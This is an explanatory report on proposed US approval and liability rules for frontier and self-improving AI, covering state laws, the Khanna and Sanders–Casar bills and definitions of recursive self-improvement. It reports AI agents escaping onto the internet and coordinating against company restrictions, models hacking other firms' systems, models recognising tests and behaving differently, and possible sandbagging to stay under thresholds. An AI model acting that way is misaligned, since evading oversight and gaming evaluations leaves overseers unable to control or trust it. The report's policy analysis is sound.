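# Pre-deployment approval for self-improving AI systems, and who is liable when they cause harm

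## What is an approval regime, and why is one proposed for self-improving AI?

An approval regime bars an activity until a public authority permits it, case by case. The United States applies such rules to new medicines and new airliners. In 2026, American legislators proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their bills would stop companies from releasing their most advanced systems without permission, and some would stop them from building systems that improve themselves. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Most also include rules on who pays or faces punishment when an AI system causes harm.

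These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law defines the term in its own way, typically by the computing power used to train a model and the company's revenue.

### Five ways to regulate a release

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, means to put a new model on sale on Monday, 1 March 2027.

Under a disclosure rule, Larkfield has to publish certain documents by that morning: how it looks for dangerous capabilities, say, and how the model did in its tests. Then it may sell. It may sell even if the results are alarming, so long as they are true and posted, and any pressure to hold back has to come from customers, journalists and investors. A notification rule changes the addressee. Larkfield sends its papers to an authority and starts selling without waiting for a reply. (Some notification rules add a waiting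 period of, for instance, thirty days, which gives the authority time to object and moves the rule a good way towards approval.)

In an outside audit, someone with no stake in the launch goes through Larkfield's records and checks its claims. Most audits follow a calendar, though, so if the auditors come each autumn, none may be due on 1 March. Legislators can instead require an audit before release, which makes a private firm's approval almost equivalent to a permit.

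Halting power and approval both let the state keep a model off the market. Under halting power, Larkfield can start selling its model on 1 March, and an authority or a court can order it to stop that afternoon if someone there has noticed a problem and can show enough to justify the order. Under approval, Larkfield cannot sell the model until the authority agrees. If the authority does nothing, because it is short of staff or has not understood the model, the sale goes ahead under halting power but not under approval. Much of the argument over approval is about who should bear the consequences of an authority's slowness or ignorance.

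### What three states already require

California, New York and Illinois have laws written for frontier developers, and all of them would apply to Larkfield on 1 March 2027 if it were large enough.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for developers: publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models, post a report before making a new model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

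New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, closely follows California's law, and the required frameworks and transparency reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also comes nearest to notification, because a large developer must file a statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. But the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise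 Act*, so the department learns little about the model itself.

Illinois added an audit requirement through SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From the start of 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party annually to check their compliance, which the other two states do not require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*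 (2026).

So by 1 March Larkfield must publish a framework and a report on its website and file a statement in New York, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. If it leaves something out, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million in Illinois and, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, the same in New York. For a company at the Illinois threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue.

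Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, so a person injured by the model would have to rely on general liability law, which determines who should pay once harm has occurred. Negligence makes people pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care, such as when a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. A cook scalded when a kettle's handle comes off may not have to show that anyone at the factory was careless. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence, so a demolition firm whose blasting cracks a neighbour's foundations must pay however well it laid the charges. Proposals for AI draw on all three, and their drafters also have to decide whether having a permit should reduce a developer's liability.

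### From AI that assists research to AI that runs it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems produce more capable AI systems, which are then better at producing the next ones. It comes in degrees. At the low end, a researcher asks a model for a piece of code and checks it. Further along, she gives an agent (a model that can act on a computer over many steps) a whole experiment to set up, run and write up. Beyond that, agents suggest experiments and people choose among them. At the high end, the system picks the research questions, runs the experiments and trains its successor, which then takes over the job.

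OpenAI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for nearly the whole range. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, defines RSI as the process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI systems. By that definition, RSI is plainly under way. "Full" RSI is much narrower. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay from the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes it as development that runs automatically from end to end with no human oversight, and calls it something to avoid.

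Automating AI research is also different from setting off runaway progress, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report*. In the feedback loop he describes, a better model supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and yields a still better model. Any link can be weak. If experiments need scarce computing power, for example, ten times the labour may produce far less than ten times the effort. Progress accelerates if each gain leads to a larger one, but even a fully automated laboratory runs into diminishing returns if the gains shrink. Anyone drafting a statute on self-improvement therefore has to choose the stage, between automated research and runaway progress, at which it should apply.

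### How far it had gone by late 2026

OpenAI's report contains some of the most detailed public figures. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from an estimated 23 per cent to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

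In September OpenAI had already announced an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The November figures indicate that the system can complete such tasks but usually does not.

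Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, rather than working from a fixed set. OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise, as the news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If people learn which jobs agents do well and assign them more of those, the success rate will rise without any change in the agents. People who trust their agents more may also give them harder jobs, which would lower the rate.

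The source of the ideas may be more telling. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers in charge of pretraining (the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them credited Codex with key insights. Infobae also reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still cited only human ideas.

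A second set of numbers concerns pretraining itself. The loss of a model, or its log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and a much later model, the one that began to produce major results on open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

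Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these scores for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

That bend is good evidence that pretraining began to improve faster, but poor evidence that AI was the reason. OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration chiefly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. An outsider on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and then benefited from its saved-up ideas and spare computing power at once. The measure also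 misses some kinds of progress. The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost alike, despite being nearly three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the cause in more depth, since Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave METR unusual access. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR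 had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. This is an argument for giving some public body access to such evidence, whether or not that body also gets a veto.

Naam draws a more sceptical lesson from OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The length of task that agents finish with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied, which Naam attributes to real research being messier than any test a computer can mark. This is a fair objection to forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it does not undermine the doubling that OpenAI measured on tasks of a few hours, which is already enough to change how quickly one model follows another.

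### Why these systems in particular?

Testers examine one version of a model, and whether their findings hold for the next version depends on how much has changed. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, but it extended that claim to future models only within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Most products change slowly enough that they leave such a scope gradually, if at all, but an AI system working on a more capable successor is meant to produce changes that will eventually exceed it.

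The tests become outdated along with the findings. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and he warns of the next ones: "we may not be testing for them today". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A summary in METR's *Notes* describes a comparison of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, with 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. If a successor behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave outside the test.

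Developers' own risk assessments are not always reliable. METR (2026) reviewed the treatment of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey that was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

Progress may also be too fast for any yearly procedure. Pachocki expects further new capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old slope, but less than five months at the slope since February. These estimates extend a straight line through a handful of points, so they are too rough to plan by. Still, a company could train, use and replace a model between yearly audits. Much of this would happen before any release. A model can speed up research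 as soon as its developer starts using it internally, so a rule that applies only at release comes too late. Some of the bills therefore also cover development.

This does not show that requiring approval is the right remedy. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to achieve full RSI safely, but the law it asks for in its November report would require developers to track and publish indicators of RSI. Pachocki has gone further. In September he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In November he proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

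Speed also makes approval harder to operate. An authority that needs six months to judge a system with a working life of five months will either hold up each successive system or spend its time on models that their makers have already dropped. Some supporters of approval want this delay, and they would do better to defend approval on that ground than to promise that reviewers will keep pace.

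## Which bills would require permission, and what do they say?

Two federal proposals from September 2026 would require AI developers to get permission before they act. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, has announced a Human Control Over AI Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Khanna also supports, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Khanna's proposal would forbid self-improvement until a federal agency approves it, while Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid any system that can automate AI research. Their summary of the bill mentions no permit that would make such a system legal.

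### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Only a summary of Khanna's bill is public so far. He gave it to CNBC, which reported on it on 28 September 2026. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest retelling, but it comes from a news site that had not seen the bill. Common Dreams reported only that Khanna planned to introduce it. No bill number or text appears to have been published by early December. The description below is therefore the sponsor's, and the wording could change a good deal in drafting.

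The ban would cover models that recursively self-improve and models that, without a person's involvement, change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. It would last until both federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. It is unclear from the summary whether the agency would approve self-improvement once for the whole industry or project by project. Only project-by-project decisions would make this an approval regime rather than a moratorium that the agency could lift.

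Khanna told NBC that by self-improvement he meant "AI that can train itself", which he said nobody can build yet. If the statute follows that description, the ban would stop nothing on the day it took effect, because people still direct the research even at OpenAI, where agents complete many of the smaller tasks. Until such AI can be built, the licences would matter more than the ban.

Khanna's new agency would license both the training and the deployment of models. Larkfield, the invented company that wants to start selling a model on 1 March 2027, would need one licence before its training run, months earlier, and another before the launch. The agency would therefore have a say before the model exists. But once training is finished, Larkfield's researchers might use the model to design its successor before the launch. It is unclear from the summary whether "deployment" includes use inside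 the company, and so whether they would need a further licence to do this.

Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at American power plants. Illinois will instead require developers to hire an auditor once a year. An auditor who is in the building all year could see a model while it is still in training, and would know if the company had skipped a test. This would partly solve the problem of models that are introduced and retired between annual audits. It would also require many people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that make them.

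The agency would also write technical standards for sandboxes (closed testing environments), air gaps (the physical separation of a computer from outside networks), kill switches, and controls to stop models from escaping onto the internet. It would regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before they released a model.

The criminal provisions in Khanna's bill target individuals. They would penalise employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. The reported wording on safeguards is too broad to enact as it stands. Safety testers routinely switch off a model's refusals to find out what it could do for someone who got round them, so a literal reading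 would criminalise the people doing the most useful tests. An exception for authorised testing would fix this, and the bill may well contain one.

Khanna had been moving towards criminal penalties for some weeks. On 12 September, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down, Khanna responded in a video that anyone whose AI does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Stan reports that Khanna based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, and not on what AI executives had asked for. METR already does the kind of work the embedded auditors would do, so it has some interest in the outcome, but it also knows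 better than most what access an auditor needs.

### What Sanders and Casar would ban for good

The Sanders–Casar proposal is further along. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither has become law.

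The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence present it as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders dated 3 September, they say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards. Since then, they say, models from all three companies had broken into other companies' systems, and more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own and worked together against the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors conclude that such promises need to be backed by law. The delay at OpenAI is their strongest point, because a company cannot pause in response to something it has not noticed.

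The bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The definition became narrower before the bill reached Congress. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which accompanied the September announcement, proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By the sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human performance in most domains. A system that only matched people at many kinds of work would have been permanently banned under the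 earlier version but might qualify for approval under the later one.

A further prohibition may matter more in practice because it would apply sooner. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that works from the bill's text. The bill defines this as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six such characteristics. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

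The ban on precursors covers use inside the company as well as release. The words "possess" and "fund" extend it beyond developers to investors and anyone who keeps a downloaded copy of a model. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and it does so through this ban.

Reason objects that the provision would outlaw the models that frontier laboratories have today. The sponsors have made that objection hard to answer by saying in their press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Elsewhere in the release, Casar describes the trait more narrowly, as the capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", and a court might read "automate" in that sense. But the bill also covers systems that only "greatly accelerate" research while people remain in charge,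 and a sponsor's description in a press release would not remove those words.

A developer whose model had one of these traits might be able to keep it. The new department would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. So a company could make a precursor legal by training the trait out of it, if it knew how. Removing the ability to do AI research would be difficult, because a model does research with much the same programming and reasoning skills that its customers pay for.

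### What the department could approve

Systems without these traits would go through a pause and then an approval process. The pause covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. Ten thousand chips, each carrying out $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in

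$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{4}\times 10^{15}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about twelve days. Large developers own many times that number of chips. The research group Epoch AI has put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly twice the threshold. The line is also a tenth of the $10^{26}$ operations at which California's law for frontier developers begins to apply. Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and that is true, but it would pause a good deal more than the handful of models at the very top.

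During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.) If the bill took effect on 1 February 2027, Larkfield would have to cancel its 1 March launch. It could presumably keep selling last year's model if that model had none of the forbidden traits, but it could not retrain it. Read literally, the bill would forbid even retraining to repair a safety fault. A workable statute would need to let developers make such repairs, perhaps under the department's supervision.

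The pause would begin at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Neither her account nor the sponsors' summary gives an end date. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, the department took over 22 existing agencies, staff included, within a few months. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have far fewer experts to inherit and would have to compete for recruits with the companies it regulates. The Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's secretary, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund it, without voting for a longer pause. This may appeal to people who think frontier development should stop, but it is a serious drafting defect for anyone who wants a working approval system.

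Once the pause ended, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as a national bank needs one from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would also have to require firms to submit a plan for each system before developing it and get final approval before deploying it publicly. A new board of experts would provide scientific and technical advice.

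Congress would require approval but leave the department to decide, through those rules, what a developer must show to get it. There is a sensible reason to delegate this, since any test Congress wrote into a statute in 2026 would be out of date within a year or two. But the same law could then be almost a ban under one secretary and almost a formality under the next.

Roll Call's description, which refers to "public" deployment, also suggests that the bill treats internal use quite differently from release. The department would approve a model before its public release, while the pre-development plan and the ban on precursors would govern its use inside the company. A company could therefore use a model that speeds up research moderately, but not "greatly", to develop its successor without approval, unless the department's rules added that step. Khanna's training licence would at least require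 an official decision earlier in the process.

### The penalties

People who recklessly breach certain provisions of the Sanders–Casar bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also promise the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Their summary does not explain the phrase, which usually means that the state dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business. Under a charter system, revoking the charter of a firm that works only on AI would have nearly the same effect.

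In American criminal law, a person is reckless if she is aware of a substantial risk and disregards it without good reason. A manager at Larkfield might see two test results suggesting that a new model can run AI experiments unaided, and approve it for use without ordering more tests. A law that punishes recklessness might apply to her, but a law that requires knowledge probably would not, because she would not have known that the model had a forbidden trait.

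Reason counts the Sanders–Casar bill's recklessness standard among its faults. But a law that punished only knowing violations would give every company a reason to avoid finding out what its systems could do. Recklessness is a reasonable standard where the forbidden act is clear, such as selling a model without ever applying for approval. It is much harsher when applied to traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, because informed people disagree about which traits those are, and an engineer may guess wrong. Khanna's summary is more cautious on this point, with penalties for those who "knowingly" deploy an unauthorised system. The Sanders–Casar bill could use his standard for its ban on precursors and keep recklessness for its approval rules.

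The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the new department would work on this with the State Department. The domestic prohibitions would apply even without such an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

### Earlier attempts

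The idea of licensing advanced AI is older than these bills. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, turned the idea into a full model bill in April 2024. The bill sorted AI systems into four levels of concern and created a federal administration with emergency powers. Developers would need the administration's permission before they trained or deployed a system of high concern. Congress never took up the bill, but much of its structure reappears in Khanna's summary, including separate permission for training and for deployment.

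California's SB 1047, from the same year, often comes up in this history, though it would not have required official approval. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the attorney general could have taken them to court if they got it wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, kept the safety plans and incident reports and dropped most of the rest.

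Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025, when they introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) as S. 2938. The federal bill is less of an approval requirement than it looks. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and provide what the programme needed, including detailed information on a model's training and architecture. Under the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. That is at least $365 million over a year, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

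Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes demanding tests: classified evaluations, third-party assessments, and attacks on a model's safeguards at least as strong as those that real users attempt. The government would also prepare for the most extreme cases, with nationalisation among the options. But the condition for deployment is cooperation with the programme, so a developer that handed over everything could sell its model even if it did alarmingly badly in the tests. The Energy Department would need some other law to act on the dangers it found.

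That makes S. 2938 a useful intermediate step. It would have given federal officials experience testing frontier models before anyone asked them to approve or reject one, and it had a Republican sponsor. The Sanders–Casar bill would give a new department the power to decide before it had tested any models. That may be necessary if the danger is as close as the sponsors believe, but the first decisions would come from people who were still learning how to make them.

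### Prospects after the November elections

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report from the day of the Senate introduction, said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that has not passed expires when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders and Casar will then have to reintroduce theirs under new numbers, and Khanna will have to introduce his in the new Congress if he does not do so within weeks.

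In September the sponsors asked Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party retook the House and Senate in the November midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, has since asked for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be at the top of the Democratic agenda from "day 1".

President Donald Trump can still veto bills after the elections. He told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, although it contains some measures on national security. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Neither party has held that many seats in both chambers since the 1960s. Unless Trump changes his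 mind, an approval law needs many Republican votes to pass before 2029. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to judge the technology than the people building it.

Even groups that worry about superintelligence disagree about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited its sponsors with taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Amodei offered one on 30 November in an outline of possible legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would let the government block models it judged unsafe after independent testing. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. This waiting period would slow self-improvement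 without requiring approval, since developers could proceed once it ended. Amodei called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied the same night that laws are better than blog posts, and again asked for a ban.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. He said it would apply "until we have better control on the situation". That would be a large change from his September bill, which has an open-ended prohibition on systems that can automate AI research, and it would bring him close to Khanna's position. The skinny bill has a better chance of passing than a new cabinet department, if only because it would need less money and fewer officials, but somebody would still have to decide when control was good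 enough. Its drafters would also have to define recursive self-improvement, a term that appears only once in the September bill, according to Reason, and is not defined there.

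## Which systems and activities would need permission?

Casar's skinny bill will need a definition that an engineer can apply to a real system. The definition could be based on the computing power used in training, what the system can do in tests, what it does to itself, or how much of a company's AI research it carries out and how fast that research moves. The September proposals already mix these approaches. Sanders and Casar use computing power for their pause and capabilities for their bans, while Khanna's summary is mostly about conduct.

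Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has three systems in its research department. The first is a coding assistant that writes code when a researcher asks, and the researcher checks the code before using it. The second is a team of agents that plans and runs training experiments, but a member of staff approves each experiment before it starts. The third is a loop in which, every night and with nobody watching, a small model writes its own exercises, trains on the answers it gets right, tests the new version and replaces the old version with it. The assistant and the agents both run on Larkfield's main model, which took $3\times10^{26}$ operations to train. The loop started from a model that took $2\times10^{24}$, and each night adds $10^{23}$.

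### Training compute

A compute rule covers every model whose training uses more than a set number of operations. Its great advantage is that regulators can apply it before a model is trained. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. But they know roughly how big a training run will be before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. The rule also does not affect most of the industry, since only a few companies can afford runs of that size.

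But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 per cent confidence interval), according to *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique of OpenAI's safety thresholds on the forum LessWrong. A tenfold saving takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ halvings. So a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would need $10^{25}$ in 15 months to four years, and a threshold that stayed at $10^{26}$ would no longer cover it.

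A developer has several ways to stay below the training-compute threshold. It can stop training at $9.9\times10^{25}$ operations, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. It can also use its chips to run the finished model for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. California closes one gap by counting later fine-tuning towards its threshold.

No such repair fixes the main weakness, which is that the rule applies to a model, while self-improvement is something a company does with a model. Larkfield's assistant and its agents run on the same model, so they fall on the same side of any compute threshold. The loop, the only one of the three systems that improves itself unattended, would stay under the Sanders–Casar threshold of $10^{25}$ for 80 nights and under California's $10^{26}$ for 980 nights, or two years and eight months. These figures assume the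 law adds together the compute used each night. If it counts each night as a separate run, the loop never reaches either threshold.

### Measured capability

A capability rule depends on what a model can do, however little it cost to train. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company wrote for itself, lists "AI Self-improvement" among three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, and sets two levels for it. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of that would be either an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

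At High, the framework requires stronger security. At Critical, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI based this on five sets of tasks. In one, the model had to track down 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, or 32 of the 41, which is below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High. In another, the model had to make a small language model train as fast as possible on one chip. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that this does not demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the frontier. The other tasks were writing low-level code for OpenAI's hardware,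 improving small open models within five hours, and entering machine-learning competitions.

That definition concerns the model's effect on the whole company, while those tests measure how well it does set tasks. OpenAI placed Astra below High in the same month that it announced its automated research intern. At about the same time, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. These statements are compatible, since an intern is not a mid-career engineer and research can speed up a good deal before it reaches OpenAI's threshold for High. But if legislators had used High as the trigger for a licence, none of September's developments would have needed one.

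A capability rule also misses abilities that the tests don't measure, including those that appear only when many copies of a model work together with good tools. OpenAI says that it tried various prompts and supporting software, and that its results are still a lower bound on what Astra can do. A company whose licence depended on a low score would have less reason to make that effort, and could try less hard to bring out the model's best performance in order to stay below the threshold.

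Astra did reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI put it on sale after adding safeguards that its leaders judged sufficient. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI's framework let the company make it alone. An approval law would give that decision to the authority.

### Conduct

Khanna is targeting AI systems that change themselves, which he has described in at least three ways. In a September video, he described AI "able to improve itself and exceed human capability", according to the Los Angeles Times. On NBC, he described AI that can train itself, IANS reported. *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, in Common Dreams, describes the target as AI capable of improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input.

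Whether Larkfield's loop needs permission may depend on which wording is chosen. The NBC wording covers it because it trains itself. The other two may not, because it does not exceed human capability and its objective stays the same from night to night. The words "capable of" cause a further difficulty, because they turn a rule about conduct back into a rule about capability. An inspector can check from the logs whether a system retrained itself last night, but would need tests and experts to determine whether it could have.

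A rule that stuck to conduct would be the easiest of the four to enforce. It needs no measure of intelligence, and it deals cleanly with systems that tamper with their own shutdown controls or monitoring, which hardly any honest product has to do. (The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced in July, approaches this from the other side: developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.)

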